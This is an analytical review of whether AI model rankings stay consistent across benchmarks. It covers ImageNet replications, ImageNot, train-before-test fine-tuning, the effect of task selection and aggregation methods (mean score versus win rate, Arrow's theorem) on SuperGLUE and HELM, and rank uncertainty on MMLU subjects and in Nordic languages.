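| Rule for choosing images | Average tick rate | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old images' tick rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
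| At least 70% of workers ticked the image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-ticked images per class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked the labels in all three sets, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between them. In each set the new scores still lay close to a straight line when plotted against the old ones. Accuracy on ImageNet therefore depends heavily on details of image selection that have little effect on the ranking.

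The new images may be harder for models but not for people. Nine graduate students labelled the hardest 5% of images from the old and new CIFAR-10 tests and averaged 0.8 points higher on the new ones. The experiment was small, and the researchers call it preliminary.

They also give a simple mathematical model of how scores can fall together, while warning that it may not be the true explanation. Each model has a skill s, and each image has a difficulty. Difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that a model gets an image right is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which gives 50% at zero and rises towards 100%. Averaging over all the images gives

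accuracy = Φ((s − μ) ÷ √(σ² + 1)).

Suppose σ is 1 and two models have skills of 1.0 and 0.8. On a test with μ = 0, they score 76.0% and 71.4%. On a harder test with μ = 0.5, they score 63.8% and 58.4%. Both lose more than 12 points, and the better model's lead grows from 4.6 points to 5.4, as in the real data. A new test changes μ and σ in the same way for every model, so it can't change their order.

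The result depends on each model having only one skill. If the models had separate skills for animals and vehicles, a new mix of images could change which model ranks first. A ranking should therefore carry over better when a single number comes closer to describing each model's skill.

### A dataset built to be unlike ImageNet

The rebuilt tests closely resembled the old ones. When Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell new CIFAR-10 test images from old ones, the best network was right 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing, though having only 3,200 training images may have limited its accuracy. The high τ is therefore evidence only that rankings hold on new items of the same kind.

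Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot* to match ImageNet's scale, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, but to differ from it as much as possible in other ways. The images come from LAION-5B, which contains more than five billion captioned pictures from the web. Salaudeen and Hardt started with the nouns in the captions and removed those that ImageNet uses, had too few pictures or were unsafe for work. For each remaining noun, a language model measured how closely the captions matched the noun's dictionary definition. They used a model trained only on text so that the selection wouldn't favour pictures resembling ImageNet's. Nobody checked the labels by hand, and many are wrong.

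ImageNot's classes are also less alike than ImageNet's. ImageNet has 147 categories of dog, while ImageNot's classes are unrelated things such as cleats and batter. A network learned to tell which dataset an image came from with 97% accuracy.

Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine designs from scratch on ImageNot. They ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, from most to least accurate: EfficientNet V2, ConvNeXt, Vision Transformer, ResNet-152, Inception V3, DenseNet-161, MobileNet V3, VGG-19 and AlexNet. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, so on both datasets the best design was right about 1.5 times as often as AlexNet. The researchers knew which order to expect, so to avoid unintentionally tuning the models towards it, they gave every design the same tuning budget and widened the range of settings only if a model failed to train at all.

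Most of these pairs were unlikely to swap, which makes a τ of 1 less surprising even between such different datasets. The designs date from 2012 to 2022, and their ImageNet scores are an average of 3.5 points apart, more than four times the largest gap that reversed in the rebuilt tests. Only the few close pairs, such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, test the claim. If three neighbouring pairs had been equally likely to fall in either order, the ranking would still have matched by chance one time in eight.

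Other results from the same study suggest that some of the close pairs are hard to separate. When the researchers averaged accuracy over 17 versions of the test images, most of them blurred, cropped or otherwise altered, ConvNeXt overtook EfficientNet V2 on both datasets, so the pair's order was still the same on both. On CIFAR-10, where the researchers trained each model three times, the error bars of most of the best models overlapped.

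The choice of designs may also have helped the rankings hold. Salaudeen and Hardt picked influential designs, judging influence partly by whether the major software libraries include them. A design that worked on ImageNet but failed on other data would have been less likely to get into those libraries.

None of this weakens their main argument much. They wanted to know whether the field would have recognized the same breakthroughs with another benchmark, and breakthroughs tend to be large. The result is far less useful for choosing between two current models whose scores differ by a point.

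The ImageNet ranking holds less consistently on other image data. Simon Kornblith and colleagues had earlier tested 16 ImageNet models on a range of image tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the models' order was almost unchanged on tasks such as CIFAR-10, but Salaudeen and Hardt note that it didn't replicate cleanly on some smaller and older datasets. *LOVM* (2023) compares ways of choosing an image model based on a written description of the task. The simplest, always following the ImageNet ranking, missed clear changes in order between datasets. The order varied more on images other than natural photographs and on tasks other than classification.

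ImageNet's labels become a problem near the top of the ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of its images have more than one plausible label, but the dataset accepts only one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compares models' scores on the original labels with their scores on corrected ones. The two scores rose together linearly among the weaker half of the models, but the relationship weakened among stronger ones. A small lead at the top may therefore partly reflect whose labels a model matches, as with the disputed answers in SQuAD. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about how models rank on image classification but not about how accurate they will be. That seems right for models with clear gaps between them.

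### Language models on 24 benchmarks

Model rankings agree much less across language benchmarks. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks and calculated τ for all 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average was 0.52, which means that two typical benchmarks put about 24% of model pairs (440 of 1,830) in opposite orders, compared with under 2% on the rebuilt ImageNet.

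The comparison puts language models at a slight disadvantage, because the rebuilt ImageNet repeats one task while the 24 language benchmarks range from grammar to medicine. But differences in subject explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. GSM8K and MathQA both test mathematics, yet the τ between their rankings was only 0.55. NQ-Open, which asks factual questions without giving options, agreed least with the other benchmarks, with an average τ of 0.23.

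The models also varied widely in size, from 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 14 billion, 200 times as many. One would expect their rankings to be more consistent across benchmarks than those of closely matched models.

### Unequal preparation

Zhang and colleagues blame "training on the test task," a term introduced earlier by Dominguez-Olmedo and others. Developers train their models on different mixtures of data, many of them secret, and some include a lot of material that resembles a particular benchmark. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice science questions will do well on a science quiz even if that quiz's questions were not in its training data. This problem is different from leaked answers and harder to detect. In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang compares it to an exam where some students happen to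 have taken a course on the same material.

Their remedy, train-before-test, gives every model the course. For each benchmark they took these steps:

1. They took the training set that came with the benchmark, having chosen only benchmarks that supply at least 1,000 training examples. If there was no separate validation set, they set aside 20% of the training examples as one.
2. They fine-tuned every model on the training set, meaning that they trained it a little further on those examples, for five passes through the data. They used a cheap method that adjusts only a small part of the model.
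3. They repeated this at three learning rates, which control how much each example changes the model, and kept the version that did best on the validation set.
4. They ranked the resulting models on the test set.

Fine-tuning each model separately for each benchmark produced 1,464 models. Agreement between rankings rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. After fine-tuning, two typical benchmarks ranked some 220 pairs of models in opposite orders, down from 440. NQ-Open's average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

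The table shows average agreement among benchmarks on the same subject:

| Subject | Benchmarks | τ as released | τ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 9 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 4 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Question answering | 5 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Physics, biology and chemistry | 2 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 2 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

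After the models were fine-tuned, benchmarks on different subjects ranked them almost as similarly as benchmarks on the same subject did. Agreement between language understanding and natural science benchmarks, for instance, rose from 0.33 to 0.71.

This also helps explain the contrast with images. Salaudeen and Hardt trained every design on ImageNot before testing it there, so their models were equally prepared. It is fairer to compare their result with the language rankings after fine-tuning. Agreement between those rankings is still well below a τ of 1, but it was measured across 61 models, many of which were close together.

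Fine-tuning might create the agreement by hiding real differences between models, leaving only their capacity to learn from a few thousand examples. To address this, Zhang and colleagues measured the models' perplexity (how poorly they predict text) on Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange posts and scientific papers from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. For base models, which have had no training in following instructions, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted the benchmark ranking after it with an average τ of 0.78, so at least for these models, the order already existed before fine-tuning. For instruction-tuned models, the figure was only 0.51. The researchers attribute this to instruction tuning, which tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting general text. That is plausible, but fine-tuning may still explain some of the agreement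 among instruction-tuned models, which are the ones most people use.

The choice of benchmarks may have helped a little too. The researchers dropped six because of problems during fine-tuning, such as over 20% of models failing to improve. Train-before-test may work less well on benchmarks like those.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found support for the same cause using a different method, which needs no training set. A model first practises on a single question with a known answer to learn the format. It then answers the benchmark's other questions repeatedly, and the training rewards its most frequent answer to each, without using the correct answers. This also brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA closer together. To check whether practising on the test questions gave models an unfair advantage, the researchers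 trained them on half the questions of a mathematics test and found that they scored nearly the same on the other half.

The researchers then compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other groups had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published results, these versions beat the original by an average of 27 points. After all the models received the same further training, the gap almost vanished, and the original overtook several of the fine-tuned versions. One version, which had been trained on the outputs of the much stronger model DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead, so unequal preparation doesn't explain every difference.

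### A single factor

If one number described each model's ability, as in the model of skill and difficulty above, every benchmark would rank the models in the same order, apart from noise. Zhang and colleagues tested how close their data come to this by applying principal component analysis to a table of scores, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each model. This method finds one number per model that, with a separate weight for each benchmark, accounts for as much of the variation in the table as possible. It then finds a second number per model to account for the remaining variation, and so on.

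For the models as released, the first component accounted for 70% of the variation and the second for 13%. After fine-tuning, these shares were 86% and 7%. Among models of the Qwen family alone, the first component's share rose from 74% to 93%. Earlier researchers interpreted the smaller components as separate abilities, such as reasoning or coding. Zhang and colleagues think they may instead reflect which tasks each model had been trained on.

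The 86% is partly due to the choice of models, which span a 200-fold range of sizes. Across that range, the large models will beat the small ones at almost everything, and the first component does rise with training compute. The Qwen models also range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The remaining 14% of the variation matters little when comparing a tiny model with a large one, but it could easily determine the order of two models of equal size. Repeating the analysis on models of similar size would show how much it matters. But the choice of models can't explain the rise from 70% to 86%, because the models were the same both times.

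It is still unclear what the factor consists of. Zhang names scale as the strongest correlate but says that data quality, architecture and training choices also contribute.

### What the new ranking measures

Train-before-test ranks models by what they can do after training on the task. Zhang and colleagues call this "potential" and present the method as an addition to ordinary testing. It suits a developer choosing which model to build on, or a firm that plans to fine-tune one on its own documents. A person who will use a model as released needs the ordinary ranking. For example, the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have nearly the same underlying ability as its fine-tuned versions, but it gives worse answers to mathematics questions.

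The method also takes a lot of computation, and with three learning rates the study needed nearly 4,400 training runs. It is often impossible to apply, because many newer benchmarks come without training data and some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models. All 61 models in the study were released before 2025, and none had more than 14 billion parameters. It is unknown whether the largest commercial models would also rank consistently.

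"The same preparation" can also mean different things depending on the training data. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning problems. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Because they tested only one model, the experiment can't show whether rankings would change as well. Rankings would stay the same if every model's score shifted by a similar amount. Using a benchmark's own training set avoids having to choose the data, but that set may not match the test well. MMLU's training set, for example, consists largely of reading-comprehension questions, while its test covers general knowledge.

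Zhang and colleagues object to the argument that benchmarks don't need to agree because users can pick the one closest to their own work. They reply that even benchmarks of the same skill disagree, that no benchmark matches a real application exactly, and that users often adapt models anyway. The first two points are a good reason not to rely on a single benchmark. But part of the disagreement behind the τ of 0.52 comes from which tasks each model has practised. Models are better at tasks they have practised, so for someone who won't adapt the model, that part reflects a real difference in ability rather than an error that fine-tuning corrects.

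## SuperGLUE and HELM with different tasks and rivals

Most language benchmarks combine several tasks, so their designers must choose the tasks and a way to turn the results into one ranking. Both choices can change which model comes first. Under one popular method, adding a new model to the leaderboard can also reverse the order of two models already on it.

### Choosing the tasks

SuperGLUE (2019) ranks models by their mean score on eight language-understanding tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) recomputed the ranking of about 55 models for every possible combination of these tasks. Most of the models were variants of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, and many differed only in details.

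The 70 possible combinations of four of the eight SuperGLUE tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orders for the top three or top five models. The eight tasks individually also had six different winners. On average, a single task's ranking agreed with the full SuperGLUE ranking at a τ of 0.65, even though each task is part of the full score.

The count of different orders makes the ranking look less stable than it is, because among 55 similar models, a single swap between fourth and fifth place counts as a new top-five order. The researchers also didn't run random splits, so some of the variation may come from small tasks with noisy scores. The six different winners are stronger evidence of instability, because any two sets of four tasks share two tasks on average, and sets with no tasks in common would probably disagree more.

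In a smaller comparison of ten designs, Dehghani and colleagues list the top five for 11 selections of tasks. The Switch Transformer, which ranked first on all eight tasks combined, came first or second in ten of the selections and fourth in the other. Four designs took first place at least once, and three weak designs never reached the top five.

The same study found similar results outside language. VTAB tests image models on 19 tasks in three groups: ordinary photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and questions about the layout of a scene. Of the 32 models tested, a different one won each group. Long Range Arena compares designs for processing long inputs. Its leader lost first place in two of the four reported cases where the researchers left out one task. This is strong evidence that its lead depended on those tasks, because leaving out one task usually favours the existing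 leader.

The researchers call this a "benchmark lottery" because a method succeeds partly when its strengths happen to match the tasks a field has adopted. Their example is GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. Seven of its nine tasks involve judging how two or more pieces of text relate to each other, which suits models that can compare every word of one text with every word of the other. Other equally practical tasks might have encouraged other designs. The argument is most convincing for close rivals, since the nine image designs that kept their order on ImageNot had larger gaps between them.

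Designers also choose how much each item counts. Swaroop Mishra and Anjana Arunkumar proposed in 2021 that leaderboards weight items by difficulty. A plain average over items of unequal difficulty can inflate scores and make rankings unreliable, as *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the problem. Weighting by difficulty can reverse the order of two systems, as can changing the mix of law and biology questions. But it requires deciding which items are hard, and NIST's results on GPQA-Diamond suggest that question writers' difficulty labels are a poor guide.

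### Mean scores and win rates

A mean over tasks makes sense only if the tasks' scores are on comparable scales. On a benchmark of 46 Atari video games, AI players outscore people by orders of magnitude on a few games, and those games dominate the mean. Researchers therefore often report the median instead, but Dehghani and colleagues found that the mean and the median sometimes rank the AI players differently.

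HELM, a long-running set of leaderboards from Stanford University, had a similar problem. Its 2023 edition ran 31 models on ten tests. Some tests scored exact matches with the right answer, while the translation test scored overlap with a reference translation. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) considered averaging these metrics hard to justify and ranked models by mean win rate instead. A model's mean win rate is the share of rival models it beats on each test, averaged over all the tests.

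GPT-4 had the highest mean win rate on HELM. But Liang and colleagues name the best model for six of the ten tests, and each of the six had a different one. GPT-4 was best only at legal questions among those six. GPT-4 Turbo was best at medical questions but ranked below GPT-4 overall because it was worse at following instructions, and HELM penalized correct answers in the wrong format.

A win rate depends on the rival models, though not on the units of each test. A win rate of 80% against weak models may be less impressive than 60% against strong ones. Liang and colleagues acknowledged this dependence as a disadvantage. The choice of rivals can also change the order of the models.

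### What a fourth model can do

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, explain this by treating a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system based only on rankings can have all of a short list of reasonable properties. For a benchmark with at least three models and three tasks, they are:

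- If one model ranks above another on every task, it also ranks above it overall.
- No single task decides the overall order regardless of the other tasks.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- The method gives a complete ranking for any combination of task rankings.

Mean win rate lacks the third property, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Zhang and Hardt illustrate the failure with nine tasks and three models, here called A, B and C, and then add a fourth model, D:

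| Tasks | Order of three models | Order with D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | A B C | A B D C |
| 5 to 7 | B C A | B D C A |
| 8 and 9 | C A B | C A B D |

At first, A beats B on six tasks and C on four, for ten wins. B beats A on three tasks and C on seven, also for ten. C has seven wins. The paper divides each model's wins by the number of tasks times the number of models, so A and B tie at 10/27 and C has 7/27.

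When D joins, A beats it on six tasks, B on all nine and C on two. The win rates become 16/36 for A, 19/36 for B and 9/36 for C. (The paper prints 17/36 for A, a slip that doesn't affect the conclusion.) B now leads A, although A, B and C are in the same order on each task as before.

D comes directly behind B on every task, as a slightly weaker version of B might. Adding D gives B nine more wins but A only six. If D had instead come directly behind A on every task, A would have gained nine wins and B only three, and A would have led. Under this method, a developer could therefore improve a model's position by also entering a weaker version of it.

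Adding a model can also reorder the others in real results. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on high-school world history by their average rank for accuracy, speed and answer length, which gives the same order as a mean win rate. Claude 3 Opus came third. They then added a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They searched for such cases in 57 school and university subjects and found at least one in 44 of them.

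The new model is arguably somewhat relevant. If many models rank between two others on a task, the gap between the two is probably large, and a ranking alone doesn't show that. But how many models fall in the gap depends on which ones are on the leaderboard, and a developer can influence that.

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover rankings by mean score, because means use the size of each gap between models as well as their order. Adding a model to a leaderboard based on means leaves every other model's score unchanged. However, tasks with a wide spread of scores affect the ranking more.

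### Diversity and sensitivity

Zhang and Hardt then measured how easily such changes could alter real rankings. For leaderboards that rank models by mean score, they considered replacing some of a task's correct labels with random ones. This shrinks every gap between models' scores on the task by the same proportion, so the order on that task stays the same, but the overall ranking can still change.

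For example, suppose model A scores 90 and 60 on two tasks with two possible answers per item, and model B scores 80 and 68. A leads with a mean of 75 to B's 74. If half the labels in the first task become random, both models score 50% on those items, so their scores on that task fall to 70 and 65. B now leads by 66.5 to 65. Halving the weight of the first task would have the same effect on the ranking.

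Sensitivity is the largest change in the ranking that an algorithm can produce in this way. The paper reports it as the share of model pairs that swap order and as the largest number of places any model moves, divided by the length of the list. The true values could be higher because the algorithm may miss the worst case.

Diversity measures how much the tasks disagree. One adds up each model's ranks over all n tasks, and calculates S, the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. With m models,

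diversity = 1 − 12S ÷ (n²(m³ − m)).

Diversity is 0 when every task gives the same order, which puts the totals as far apart as possible, and near 1 when the task rankings are unrelated, which puts the totals close together. The table below includes the average Spearman's ρ between pairs of tasks, calculated from diversity, for three benchmarks. The company Hugging Face runs OpenLLM, a leaderboard for open models.

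| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Diversity | Average ρ between tasks | Pairs swapped | Longest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 28 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 12% | 9 places |
| GLUE | 9 | 87 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 11% | 62 places |
| OpenLLM | 6 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 54% | 85 places |

Across seven benchmarks that rank models by mean score, rankings were more sensitive to task weights when the tasks were more diverse. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 when sensitivity was measured by pairs of models that swapped order, and 0.77 when it was measured by the largest change in any model's rank. Some link is inevitable, because if all tasks agree, no choice of weights can change the order. Zhang and Hardt also found that none of the benchmarks had a much better trade-off between diversity and sensitivity than a straight line drawn between two artificial extremes, one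 with identical tasks and one with random scores.

These are worst cases, though, and the algorithm could randomize 99% or more of a task's labels, which lets one task count at least 100 times as much as another. When it had to keep at least half of the correct labels, no task could count more than twice as much as another. In the worst case for OpenLLM under that limit, 13% of pairs still swapped order, and the longest move was about 45 places. That is a large change, given that few people could say why one of the six tasks shouldn't count double.

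OpenLLM's high diversity may be partly due to the choice of models. Its diversity is almost exactly what six unrelated tasks would produce, about 0.83, but it would be odd if science questions and mathematics problems had nothing in common. The researchers used only the top 100 of several thousand models. A model with a poor score on one task needs very good scores on others to get into that group, so the selection itself makes the task rankings seem less similar. The rankings would probably be much more similar across the whole leaderboard.

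SuperGLUE's eight tasks produced six different winners in *The Benchmark Lottery*, but they agree closely here. *The Benchmark Lottery* ranked 55 variants of similar designs, while these rankings compare 28 entries from the public leaderboard, which probably have larger gaps between them. How stable SuperGLUE's ranking is therefore depends on the models as well as the tasks. Rankings can also disagree because some models are better prepared for particular tasks, a difference that train-before-test tries to remove.

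Zhang and Hardt used a different test for 11 benchmarks that rank by win rate. They ranked the top fifth of models among themselves, then added whichever of the remaining models would disturb that order most. The link between diversity and sensitivity was weaker, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.50. On more than half of the benchmarks, a model moved by half the length of the list or more. But seven of the 11 come from a version of HELM that ranks only 26 image generators. The top fifth of those is about five models, so moving half the length of the list means moving only two places.

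### When a consistent ranking is possible

Arrow's theorem applies to methods that must work for any combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues reply that real results follow patterns, some of which remove the problem. They favour majority voting between pairs, which ranks A above B if more of the individual rankings put A above B, so a third model can't affect the comparison.

However, majorities can form a cycle. In the nine-task example, A beats B by six tasks to three, B beats C by seven to two, and C beats A by five to four, so every possible order contradicts at least one majority. The paper gives three conditions that each prevent cycles, though the first two also require an odd number of rankings.

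- Single-peaked rankings: the models can be arranged along a line, for example from small to large, so that each ranking has a favourite and places models lower the further they are from it in either direction.
- Group-separable rankings: any set of three or more models divides into two groups that no ranking mixes, although the rankings may differ on which group is better.
- Near-agreement: no two rankings differ on more than one pair of models.

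With three models, rankings are single-peaked if at least one model is never last. In the nine-task example, every model is last on some task. If the order on tasks 8 and 9 had been C, B, A, then B would never have been last, and the majorities would have produced the consistent order B, C, A.

Gordienko and colleagues tested majority voting on real rankings, using HELM's records for the 57 subjects of MMLU. They treated metrics, such as accuracy and speed, as the voters, rather than tasks. Across combinations of three to nine models and three to six metrics, majority voting gave a consistent order in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

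Much of that success comes from metrics that barely differ. Four of the six were versions of accuracy that differed in how much extra text or variation in format they allowed. Any three of these four always gave a consistent order. Combining one of them with speed and answer length gave a consistent order in 81% of cases. That isn't clearly better than chance, because three random rankings of three models form a cycle only once in 18 times, and 35 of the 83 model sets contained just three models.

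The study also found that the three conditions held more often when the metrics agreed more. This fits Zhang and Hardt's trade-off, since in both studies rankings that are already similar are easy to combine. In a separate collection of 80 datasets, only four met any of the conditions. Majority voting still gave a consistent order on 40 of the 80. On another 21, the full order contained a cycle, but one model beat all the others, which is enough for someone who needs only the best model.

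A consistent order can still be uncertain. When the researchers redrew the MMLU questions with replacement and recalculated accuracy, speed and length, the original winner beat every other model in 87% of redraws on average, and the whole order stayed the same in 76%.

### What HELM's leaderboards use now

HELM's most recent leaderboards rank models by mean score. They include *HELM Arabic* (Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models [CRFM], 2025) and HELM Long Context, which tests models on very long documents (Stanford CRFM, 2025). According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the project since June 2026 and will add no new evaluations to its leaderboards.

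On HELM Arabic, the method of combining test scores hardly affects which model ranks first. Arabic.AI's LLM-X had the highest mean score and the highest score on six of the seven tests. Arabic.AI also helped produce the leaderboard.

The method matters more on HELM Long Context, which ran 11 models on five tests. The table applies both methods to the published scores of the top five, counting a tie as half a win:

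| Model | Mean score | Rank by mean | Mean win rate | Rank by win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 1 | 92% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 2 | 65% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 3 | 70% | 3 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 4 | 67% | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 5 | 72% | 2 |

GPT-4.1 ranks first by both mean score and win rate, but GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick swap second and fifth place. GPT-4.1 mini is second by mean score because it did much better than the models just below it on questions that require combining several documents. That large margin raises its mean but counts the same as a narrow one in the win rate. Llama 4 Maverick had no such margin, but it is second by win rate because it came third on three of the five tests.

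Maverick's second place by win rate also depends on including the lower-ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Without it, Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash would tie at 31 wins out of a possible 45. Maverick beat Flash Lite on all five tests, but Gemini 2.0 Flash lost to it on summarization by 0.151 to 0.155, so including Flash Lite puts Maverick ahead. None of these four models has a secure rank under either method, because their means are within 0.011 of each other and each test used only 100 items.

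## MMLU by subject and nine other leaderboards by dataset

MMLU is a convenient test of whether a ranking of language models holds across subjects, because its questions are divided into 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to world religions. Xie and colleagues compared the scores of 4,272 models in 56 of them and found that the median correlation between two subjects was 0.916, though the lowest was 0.489. As with the train-before-test results, some of that correlation comes from differences in model size, since the models ranged from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters.

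### Answers, questions or subjects

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, tested how secure the MMLU ranks of 15 models are. They drew 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects and used existing records of each model's answers to them under 100 different prompts, a total of 570,000 answers per model.

For each pair of models, the test divides the average gap in accuracy by its standard error, s ÷ √n, where n is the number of units (answers, prompts or subjects) and s is the standard deviation of the gap across those units. The choice of unit changes the standard error but not the average gap. Using answers as units shows only whether the gap is reliable for this exact set of questions and prompts, while using subjects shows whether it would probably hold for a new set of similar subjects.

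To see how much this matters, suppose two models are 2 points apart, on 20% of the questions exactly one of them is right, and the choice of prompt doesn't affect their answers. Suppose also that the gap varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 8 points.

| Unit | Number of units | Standard error of the gap | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 570,000 | 0.06 points | 34 |
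| Question | 5,700 | 0.6 points | 3.4 |
| Subject | 57 | 1.1 points | 1.9 |

In the real data, using answers as units gave every model a single rank. Using subjects as units made the rank intervals overlap, so three models could plausibly rank fourth. Using prompts as units gave nearly the same result as using answers, even with only 57 prompts. Neuhof and Benjamini conclude that rankings vary more between subjects than between prompts.

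That seems right, but subjects probably explain less of the widening than the comparison suggests. Neuhof and Benjamini used questions as units only within single subjects, so their overall results have no equivalent of the table's middle row. In the invented example, the standard error grows tenfold because each question no longer counts 100 times, and then by a factor of only 1.8 because subjects differ. Some of the variation between subjects is also due to chance, and a random-split baseline would show how much.

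The models were hard to tell apart on single subjects. Several groups of models stood out in clinical knowledge, but almost none did in virology. In 27 of the 57 subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models could plausibly have ranked in the top three. The models may still differ in how good they are at virology. If two models disagree on 20% of 100 questions, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so only large gaps are detectable.

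The single ranks also depended on very small gaps. When Neuhof and Benjamini counted one model as better than another only if its lead was clearly more than 2 points, the intervals overlapped even when they used answers as the units of analysis.

### A range for a new subject

In a companion paper, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini give a way to predict where a model would rank in a subject that MMLU doesn't cover. They first calculate the model's rank interval in each known subject. They then discard roughly the most extreme quarter of the intervals' upper ends, and do the same with the lower ends. The remaining ends give the predicted range.

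The method was tried on 47 MMLU subjects and checked on the other ten. It guaranteed that each model's range of ranks would contain its true rank in a new subject at least 45% of the time, and the results met that guarantee. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's rank was steady across subjects, while the other models' ranks varied.

A 45% guarantee isn't much help to a buyer. With 47 subjects, the same formula could guarantee 90% only by using the most extreme range ends found in any subject. Nearly every model could be in the top three in nearly half of the subjects, so almost every range would probably reach the top three. The guarantee also assumes that the new subject comes from the same population as the old ones.

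A method's range can be wide because its rank on each dataset is uncertain or because its true rank changes from one dataset to the next. On TabArena, a leaderboard for methods that make predictions from tables, two of the top methods had identical ranges across 51 datasets. One, CAT, had an uncertain rank on most datasets. The other, RealMLP, had a precise rank on some and an uncertain rank on others. On a dataset about airline customer satisfaction, the interval for RealMLP's rank was one place wide, while CAT's was six. More data per dataset would narrow CAT's range but would do less to narrow the range of a method whose true rank changes between datasets.

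### Culturally sensitive questions

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) splits MMLU by whether a question requires knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Annotators reviewed 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and marked 792 (28%) as culturally sensitive. Of those, 86.5% of the questions tied to one culture were about Western culture, and 64.5% of the questions tied to one region were about North America.

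Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in 42 languages on all 2,850 questions and on each of the two parts separately. Compared with the ranking on all the questions, an average of 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive questions, by 7.3 places in total. On the other questions, an average of 3.4 models changed rank, by 3.7 places in total. The researchers took this as evidence that cultural knowledge affects rankings.

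However, the researchers compared each part with the whole, and the two parts differ in size. Even a random split would tend to change the ranking more in the smaller part. If the gap between two models on the 2,058 other questions is one point above their overall gap, the gap on the 792 sensitive questions must be 2.6 points below it. Singh and colleagues also report more volatile rankings on the sensitive questions in a balanced version, but they tested only seven models on 200 questions of each kind.

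The sensitive questions also differ from the others in subject. The humanities make up 56% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the others, while science, technology and mathematics make up 3% of the sensitive questions and 45% of the others.

*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) later avoided the problem of unequal sizes by comparing equal numbers of sensitive and other MMLU questions, about 700 of each, in English and five Nordic and Baltic languages. The two rankings of 29 models had a τ of 0.94 in Lithuanian and 0.91 in the other five languages. A τ of 0.91 means that about 18 of the 406 model pairs change order. The models ranged from 0.4 billion to 123 billion parameters, so most pairs were unlikely to swap, but the result still makes a large effect of culture on the overall ranking unlikely.

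The order of closely matched models can still change. *The Art of Asking* (2025) reports scores for five versions of a model trained on different synthetic data. The top two versions swapped places between the two kinds of question, and so did the bottom two, which gives a τ of 0.6. But the top two were 0.8 points apart on one set and 0.4 on the other, and 200 questions of each kind are too few to tell whether gaps that small are real.

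No way of dividing MMLU can show how models rank on knowledge that MMLU lacks. Thellmann and colleagues therefore also compared machine-translated MMLU with tests written in each language:

| Test | Language | Questions | τ with translated MMLU | Models shared in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (university entrance and professional exams) | Swedish | 545 | 0.89 | 5 |
| Exam-ET (school exams) | Estonian | 1,614 | 0.88 | 5 |
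| INCLUDE (local exams) | Lithuanian | 534 | 0.87 | 5 |
| NRK-Quiz (a broadcaster's quizzes) | Norwegian | 3,600 | 0.85 | 4 |
| Danish citizenship and residence exams | Danish | 668 | 0.82 | 3 |
| INCLUDE (local exams) | Estonian | 224 | 0.72 | 3 |
| SwedishFacts (people and events in Sweden) | Swedish | 1,292 | 0.51 | 3 |

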